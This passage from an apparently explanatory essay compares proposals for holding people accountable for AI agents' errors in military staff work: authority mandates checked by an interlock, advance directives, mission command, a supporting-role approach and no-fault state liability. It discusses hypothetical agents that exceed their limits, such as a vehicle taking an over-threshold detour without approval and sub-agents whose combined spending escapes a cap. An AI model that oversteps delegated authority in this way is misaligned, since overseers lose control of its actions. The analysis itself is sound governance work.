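2. Officials attach a mandate that both people and machines can read. It names the Accountable Officer and lists what the agent may do.
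3. Before each act, a program called the legal interlock compares the act with the mandate. It usually allows the act, denies it or refers it to a named person.
4. If the agent starts another agent, the second one receives its own credential, which can pass on some or all of the first agent's authority but never more.
5. When the interlock refers an act to a person, that person sees exactly what the agent proposes. The system carries out only what the person approves and records the approval under their name.
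6. If an official revokes the agent's authority, every agent that derived its authority from it loses its own.

The fourth step is a mathematical rule. If A₀ is the set of acts the first agent may perform, and A₁ and A₂ are the sets for the next two agents in the chain, then each set must contain the next:

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂

Suppose a supply agent may spend $5,000 on vehicle parts and authorizes a second agent to spend $500 on filters. The second agent cannot then authorize a third to spend $600 or to buy tyres. But this rule alone does not limit the agents' combined spending, so if the first agent starts twenty others with $500 each, they could spend $10,000. Blycha and colleagues therefore propose adding a master mandate that limits the whole group.

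The best argument for this design is that it records who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Investigators would not have to reconstruct a chain of sub-agents that no longer exist, and other registered systems would not interact with an agent that had no owner. The supply sergeant could not have connected an unregistered agent to an ordering system that followed these rules. A clerk's private agent might still gain access by using the clerk's own login.

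The design does much less to make people think about what they approve. Blycha and colleagues accept that it would record a careless approval and who gave it, but would not prevent it. The clerk who has six seconds for each of 1,200 cancellations would still have only six seconds, and the better records could make the clerk easier to blame.

The mandate could reduce that problem by allowing routine cancellations automatically and referring only the 50 medical ones to the clerk. The centre's chief, who set that rule, would answer for the automatic cancellations. A mandate can still catch only the problems its writers anticipated. An order for 40 boxes of oil filters would pass every check if it was within the spending limit and no rule covered unusual quantities.

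There is no evidence yet that the architecture reduces harm. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations that compare it with existing controls, but have not published the results. They have also not yet formally proved that authority can never grow along the chain. They invite governments to confidential commercial discussions about building such systems, so they may have a financial interest in the idea. An armed force could meanwhile adopt the simpler parts, such as a registered owner for every agent and permissions that can only shrink.

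### Command by advance instruction

Some researchers think it is a mistake to demand human control of systems that are too fast, too slow or too numerous for people to follow. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives" instead. She models them on advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

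Officers would first work with a system in exercises and simulations. They would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones, so that people could judge the decisions at a human pace. Then they would write down what the system may do. Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility are that people chose freely, had the necessary knowledge and ability, and could reasonably foresee the consequences. A major who may not meet these conditions with 90 seconds to decide could meet them during a quiet week of testing.

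In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) start from mission command, the military practice in which a commander explains what to achieve and why, and lets subordinates decide how. They would base accountability on the training, certification, orders and reporting of the whole team, including its machines, rather than on one operator's ability to intervene. They think this could work for all military uses of AI.

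In a fictional example from Hepworth and colleagues, a driverless vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back, with a recommendation, if leaving the planned route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the road, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to ask for guidance but has no signal, so it takes the detour and the commander approves it afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues present this as good mission command.

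The same behaviour would be alarming in a finance office. An agent that may pay up to $2,000 for travel without approval shouldn't pay $2,800 because the major didn't answer an email. A directive for staff work has to state what the agent does when nobody replies. For most office tasks it should wait, because a late travel payment is easier to fix than a wrong one. The officer writing the directive might reasonably let an agent managing a hospital's blood supplies proceed without a reply.

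We have good reason to doubt that people can write such instructions well. Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued in 2004 that living wills, a common kind of advance care directive, had largely failed, partly because people could not predict what they would want in an illness they had never had. Officers may be just as bad at predicting what an agent will encounter. The major also differs from a patient in accepting risks to other people's money rather than to their own body.

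But the major has an advantage over the patient, who may get only one chance. When an agent processes 400 claims a day, the major can soon see what the directive left out and revise it every week. The first lessons come at the expense of soldiers whose money goes to the wrong place in the first week, which is a reason to start with small payments.

The objection that team-based accountability may leave no individual accountable is harder to answer. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's use, and that the commander keeps ultimate authority. Both points also hold for the clinic that ran out of infusion sets, but an inquiry would still need a rule for choosing among the people in the chain.

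### Keeping agents in a supporting role

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, reject delegating any command decisions to agents. They are responding to a commercial vision of databases that reason and act by themselves. They accept that AI can help people understand a situation, but think it should never be the "primary driver" of military command. A system that does something its designers didn't anticipate may exceed what the commander intended, which they call "insubordination by algorithm".

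They also explain why a better log would not solve the problem. A system may be able to show which data it relied on most, but this does not justify what it did. Suppose an agent starts taking $300 a month from a soldier's pay to recover an old overpayment. Its log can show the overpayment and the rule that permits recovery, but not why it was right to take that much from someone with a sick child. The soldier is entitled to an explanation from a person who had a choice.

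This position is persuasive for decisions like that one, where someone must weigh a rule against a person's circumstances. It would be excessive for a task like reordering printer paper. Annett and Giordano list automated logistics among their concerns, but their argument is mostly about the use of force. They call for human judgement on "matters of consequence", so an office would have to decide which of its tasks qualify.

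Keeping agents in a supporting role also achieves less than it seems to if people approve everything the agents suggest. The clerk at the supply centre, for example, was officially the decision-maker. Annett and Giordano could fairly answer that this was not the teamwork they meant, because the clerk had no time to exercise judgement. Their proposal would then require more staff or fewer suggestions, and an office that adopted agents because it was short of staff may refuse both.

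### The state pays without finding fault

The other proposals all hold a person accountable. In 2016 the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could cause terrible harm without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so nobody could be convicted. She proposed making states liable instead, for "war torts", meaning serious violations of the law of war. Her model was the tort law that developed around industrial accidents, which could compensate an injured worker even if the factory owner had committed no crime.

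States already accept a version of this for spacecraft. Under a 1972 treaty, a country is liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not it was careless. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million.

The law has no general rule that treats the conduct of a state's machines as the state's own. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, suggests a way to create one for weapons. She imagines a base whose automated defences mistake fleeing villagers for attackers. If a fully autonomous system opens fire without any check by a person, the state is responsible under existing law because its commander was wrong to use the system that way. But Pacholska thinks it may be unfair to prosecute the commander if the weapon had passed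 its legal review and testing. She would attribute the weapon's conduct to the state, as the law already does with the conduct of soldiers and officials, though no court has yet done this for a weapon.

Her other version of the story shows the idea's limits. If human sentries confirm the threat and the commander makes an honest and reasonable mistake, she thinks there may be no violation. The state would then owe the villagers nothing, though it might choose to pay them. Staff work rarely breaches international law, and when it does, the officers' involvement already makes the breach the state's act.

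The idea could be more useful in domestic law. If an agent records failed brakes as passed and a cyclist is injured as a result, the cyclist can sue the United States only by showing that a government employee was careless. Congress could change the law so that the agent's work counted as an employee's. The cyclist would then only have to show that a careful clerk would have recorded the failure. *Feres* would still bar the injured soldier's suit, unless Congress changed that rule too.

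No-fault compensation could also help soldiers who missed promotions because an agent marked them down for taking leave. Suppose a promotion board would normally have chosen 60 of the 200 soldiers who had taken leave, but chose only 30. Nobody can tell which 30 of the other 170 lost out. If each missed promotion cost $4,800 in pay, the army could divide the total loss of $144,000 equally among the 170, giving each about $850. That is a poor substitute for a promotion, and 140 of them would receive money for a loss they never suffered, but under present law all 170 would probably get nothing.

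The strongest objection to no-fault compensation is that the public pays and nobody has a reason to improve. An army could reduce this problem by charging the compensation to the office that ran the agent. If the finance office had to pay $200 to each soldier whose money went to the wrong account, ten wrong payments a week would cost it about $100,000 a year. Restricting payments to registered bank accounts would look cheap by comparison. The office would also have a reason to dispute claims, so someone outside it should decide them.

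### Who pays, who explains and who faces punishment

These proposals are less opposed than they look, because they mostly answer different questions.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who explains | Who can face punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander owns every act | No new rule | The commander | The commander, even without fault on a strict reading |
| A named official | No new rule | The Accountable Officer, and others for their own part | Anyone who breached a duty under existing law |
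| Authority written into the system | The registered legal person, here the defence organisation | The official named in the mandate or approval | Anyone at fault under existing law, with better records as evidence |
| Advance instruction | No new rule | The commander who gave the instructions, with the team's records | Anyone at fault under existing law |
| Agents only support staff | No new rule | The person who acted on the agent's suggestion | That person, if at fault |
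| The state answers | The state | The ministry, to a court or claims office | Nobody under this rule, but other laws still apply |

An armed force could compensate soldiers without finding fault, name an official to explain each error and still punish people who ignored warnings. Combining no-fault punishment with a duty to explain would be harder. American military law requires investigators to tell a service member suspected of an offence that he or she doesn't have to make a statement. If every serious error made the commander a suspect, the person who knew most about the agent would often have good reason to stay silent.

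The US Air Force holds two investigations after serious crashes. The first is meant to prevent another crash, and its investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality. The second gathers evidence for lawsuits and discipline. A base could do the same after a failure like the clinic's shortage, with one inquiry into how three agents ran down the stock and another into whether the centre's chief should keep the post. A single late travel claim wouldn't justify two inquiries, since the office could just pay the soldier and fix the agent.
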